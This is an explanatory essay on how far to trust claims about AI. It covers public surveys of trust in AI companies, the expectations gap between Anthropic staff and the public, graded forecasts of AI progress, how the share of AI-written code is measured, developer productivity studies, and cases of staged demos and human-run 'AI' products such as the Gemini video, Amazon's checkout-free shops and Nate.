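Pew found similar caution about medicine when it surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. Six in ten were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and three in ten were comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). Yet respondents were open to AI doing many medical and administrative tasks if a person checked its work. Some of them may simply want a human to be responsible, but if Pew had asked only about comfort, they would have seemed to doubt AI's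 abilities.

### Trust in the companies

According to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, 15% of the people Anthropic surveyed trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. Companies did better on other questions. In 2025, Gallup and Bentley University found that 31% of Americans trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. So did 55% of the 1,013 AI experts Pew surveyed, although the experts were far more optimistic about the technology.

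With nearly 52,000 respondents, Anthropic's national figures have a sampling error of less than one percentage point, but the choice of question affects them far more. None of these three questions measures whether people believe what a company says about its models. Someone could believe every number in a system card and still not want the company to decide how society uses AI.

Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reduce distrust of it. In early 2025, Pew found that 58% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of all adults. Yet *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described a "night and day" gap between the public and AI insiders in an interview with podcast host Wiblin.

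### The expectations gap

Anthropic measured part of that gap by asking its staff and the public mostly the same questions. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for the study, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026).

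The question was when AI would be technically able to do each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it for that. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes several differences between the two polls. The public sample was drawn from people who had signed up for online surveys and was weighted to resemble the adult population. The staff poll covered every department but was not weighted. Members of the public could also answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers left these answers out of the percentages, so the 39% who expected a Nobel-level discovery were 31% to 34% of all public respondents.

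This does not come close to explaining the gap with the staff, which seems to come from how much work each group thought AI would do. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while employed members of the public expected 28%. The two groups don't seem to have different ideas about economics, since in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

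Anthropic's staff use its models all day and can see some unreleased ones, which may make them better judges of the near future. They also chose to work there, and many own shares that would be worth more if they were right. The survey can't separate these explanations. When Morning Consult asked the public again in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%, so the public's view can shift within weeks.

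### Scoring 18 months of forecasts

Forecasts that can now be checked give a better idea of who has judged AI well. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from early 2025 onwards with what happened. He took some from his own March 2025 article and others from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected predictions from AI experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. Todd joined the panel himself. Most of its superforecasters are called that because they finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament on world events, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

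| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
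| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most. AI researchers did better overall but were badly wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054.

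Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes, and they probably apply to other cautious forecasters. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to gain points at a steady rate, when they can keep doubling. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4% in six months, gaining two points every six months would bring it to 12% two years later, while doubling every six months would bring it to 64%. Superforecasters had an extra handicap because they had proved their skill on world politics, where assuming that things will change slowly is often a good strategy.

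Company leaders were the main group that expected too much. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18. They know about models that others haven't seen, which helps them predict, but they also gain from sounding confident. They may also be describing what their own engineers can do with a new tool, while everyone else takes longer to adopt it. Todd calls their error small, which is true for someone wondering whether AI will transform programming this decade. But an employer who stopped hiring programmers because of the six-month prediction could be in serious trouble a year before it came true.

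AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. It counts one hit among the five forecasts it had settled by September, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses were company leaders' forecasts with 2025 deadlines. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human, Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code.

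These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The Ledger marks a forecast as right or wrong at its deadline, while Todd asks how late it was. They also drew on different forecasts. The Ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions, which tend to be extreme. Todd relied largely on benchmarks and revenue, which have both grown very fast, and benchmark scores can rise faster than AI's usefulness. Several of his measures also reflect the same rapid progress, so they aren't independent tests of anyone's judgment. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, and he was defending an article that critics had accused of falling for company hype.

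He also included evidence on the other side. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most others expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now, and he thinks they were right. Someone who scored only the economic forecasts would conclude that the cautious forecasters had done well.

Some forecasts can't be clearly judged right or wrong. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* argued that its summary had misreported the panel's answers about whether progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has predicted that AI will help make a Nobel-winning discovery within 12 months, according to AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*. Nobel committees often wait decades before rewarding a discovery, so a correct prediction could go unconfirmed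 for a long time. Clark also predicted that companies run entirely by AI would earn millions of dollars within 18 months, which should be easier to judge.

### How much code does AI write?

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI was generating over 25% of the company's new code, and in April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%. That same month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories.

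These numbers depend on what counts as written by AI. Google engineers had published a larger figure than Pichai's, 50%, four months before his first statement. They were measuring code completion, where the AI suggests how to finish what an engineer is typing, and they defined its share as

AI share = accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + typed characters)

The formula excludes text that engineers paste in. If an engineer accepts 600 characters from the AI, types 400 and pastes 1,000, the AI's share is 60% by this formula but 30% of all the text added. A company could count lines, or whole changes to a program, instead of characters.

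In October 2025 Amodei said that his forecast had come true at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research judged that it had failed on the most natural reading. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its repository (Zhou 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). So the forecast was slightly early even for Anthropic, and Amodei had not limited it to Anthropic.

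Outsiders can estimate AI's share of public code. In *Science* in January 2026, Daniotti and colleagues described a program they had trained to recognise AI-written functions in Python code. They applied it to the work of about 160,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions by US developers at the end of 2024. That is close to Pichai's figure from the same period, although it covers different code and the detector makes mistakes. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis found that Claude Code was credited as an author on about 4% of new public changes on GitHub. This count misses other tools and any AI code that people pasted in without a label. Neither estimate can confirm how much of the code in Anthropic's private repository is written by AI.

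Even a correct figure for the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much AI helps. Suppose AI's share is 80%. If programmers write as much as before and AI adds four lines for each of theirs, the company has five times as much code. But there is no extra code if AI only writes lines that the programmers would have written anyway. Extra code isn't always useful, because somebody has to check and maintain it.

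In the best-known experiment on AI and productivity, METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The experiment, run in early 2025, found that they took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, which is a reason to be careful with any survey that asks programmers how much time they save. In an earlier set of experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%. Most of those developers were less familiar with their code or less experienced than METR's.

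METR's later results were different. When some of the original developers took part again with newer tools, their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought this probably understated the benefit, because many developers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. Models have improved a lot since then, so none of these studies measures what the best tools can do at the end of 2026.

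Anthropic's own account of its workplace is more recent. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Comparing people with themselves removes the problem that better programmers may adopt tools sooner, but people may still take up a tool just when they have work that suits it. Zhou adds that changes to the code rose fivefold in half a year, and that Anthropic found no significant difference in how often staff undid or deleted code written by Claude and code written by people. That suggests the extra code is not simply junk, but only Anthropic can check the records.

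The same research shows how a company's figures can change as others repeat them. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude's working sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Zhou says agents spend 80% of their time waiting. If delays took up a tenth of a session, the first statement would mean that agents wait for people only 8% of the time.

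### Edited demonstrations and hidden workers

Some company claims have been misleading however their terms are defined. In December 2023 Google released a six-minute video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to talk with a person in real time while watching their hands. Google had actually given the model still images and typed instructions. In one scene, the person made the gestures for rock, paper, scissors one after another, and Gemini appeared to recognise the game at once. Google had shown the model all three gestures together and added a hint that this was a game.

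In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had shortened the answers and the delays, and it published the instructions Gemini had actually been given in a separate blog post. When the columnist Parmy Olson asked about the difference between the video and the post, Google confirmed how it had made the video. Gemini had produced the answers, but the video gave viewers a false idea of how quickly and independently it could do so.

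Amazon's checkout-free shops are harder to judge. Cameras and sensors tracked what customers picked up, and Amazon charged them after they walked out. Citing a person who had worked on the technology, the news site The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India helped to review the footage, and that 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 had needed human review. Amazon's target was no more than 50 per 1,000. Shoppers could have suspected human involvement themselves, because receipts sometimes arrived hours after they left. In April 2024, when Amazon was removing the system from its larger grocery shops, many people concluded that the AI had been fake. Amazon replied that the reviewers mainly labelled video to train the system and checked only a small minority of visits. The two accounts differ on how much the system needed people, but both describe a real system that used AI.

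In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app used AI to buy things from any online shop without human help. According to the indictment, the app completed effectively none of its purchases automatically, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the automation figures, even among staff. The Information had reported in 2022 that people were handling most of the orders.

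The SEC has brought similar cases. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a system for taking drive-through orders, because most orders still needed human help. In 2024 two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 to settle accusations that they had made false claims about how they used AI.

To expose a company that only pretends to use AI, someone has to find the people doing the work. Customers may never notice, since an order placed by a contractor arrives just like one placed by a program. The best evidence comes from former employees, payrolls and internal records. Outsiders can often catch exaggeration about a real system more easily, because anyone can try the released product. Bloom corrected OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems using only his own list and some published papers.

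Sceptics also get such stories wrong. After the British start-up Builder.ai collapsed in May 2025, a story spread that its AI had really been 700 engineers in India. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter about software engineering, interviewed former staff and found that the company had built real AI tools, though it had also employed many human developers to build apps for customers. The better-supported accusation was that it had greatly overstated its revenue.

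### What a track record is worth

Over the past 18 months, company leaders' predictions about what AI would soon be able to do were closer to the truth than most sceptics' views, if allowed up to an extra year to come true. Demonstrations are a different kind of claim, and people who waited to try the product before believing one would have avoided being fooled by Google's video.

A good record makes a new claim more likely to be true, but how likely depends on where the claim started:

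odds after the claim = odds before × P(company says it, if true) / P(company says it, if false)

Suppose a company would announce a result 90% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Its announcement multiplies the odds that the result is true by 18. That raises a 50% chance to about 95%, but a 1% chance only to about 15%, even though the company is equally honest in both cases.

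The 5% may also be wrong for the claim in question. Leaders who predict benchmark scores have a reason to be careful, because they know everyone will see the results. A statement about an unreleased model may go unchecked for months or forever, so a company that is reliable about benchmarks could still be unreliable about its internal models. Amodei's record on forecasts also helps little in judging how often Mythos could break into Firefox, because the success rate depended on how Anthropic set up the test.

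A few frauds are equally weak evidence about an unrelated claim. Newspapers and prosecutors look for companies that lied, and nobody counts the ones that told the truth, so a list of scandals can't show what share of AI claims are false. Nate's method also works only for some products. Hundreds of contractors can place orders for a shopping app, but they couldn't impersonate a chatbot that answers millions of people within seconds, or write a 17-million-line proof that passes a computer check.
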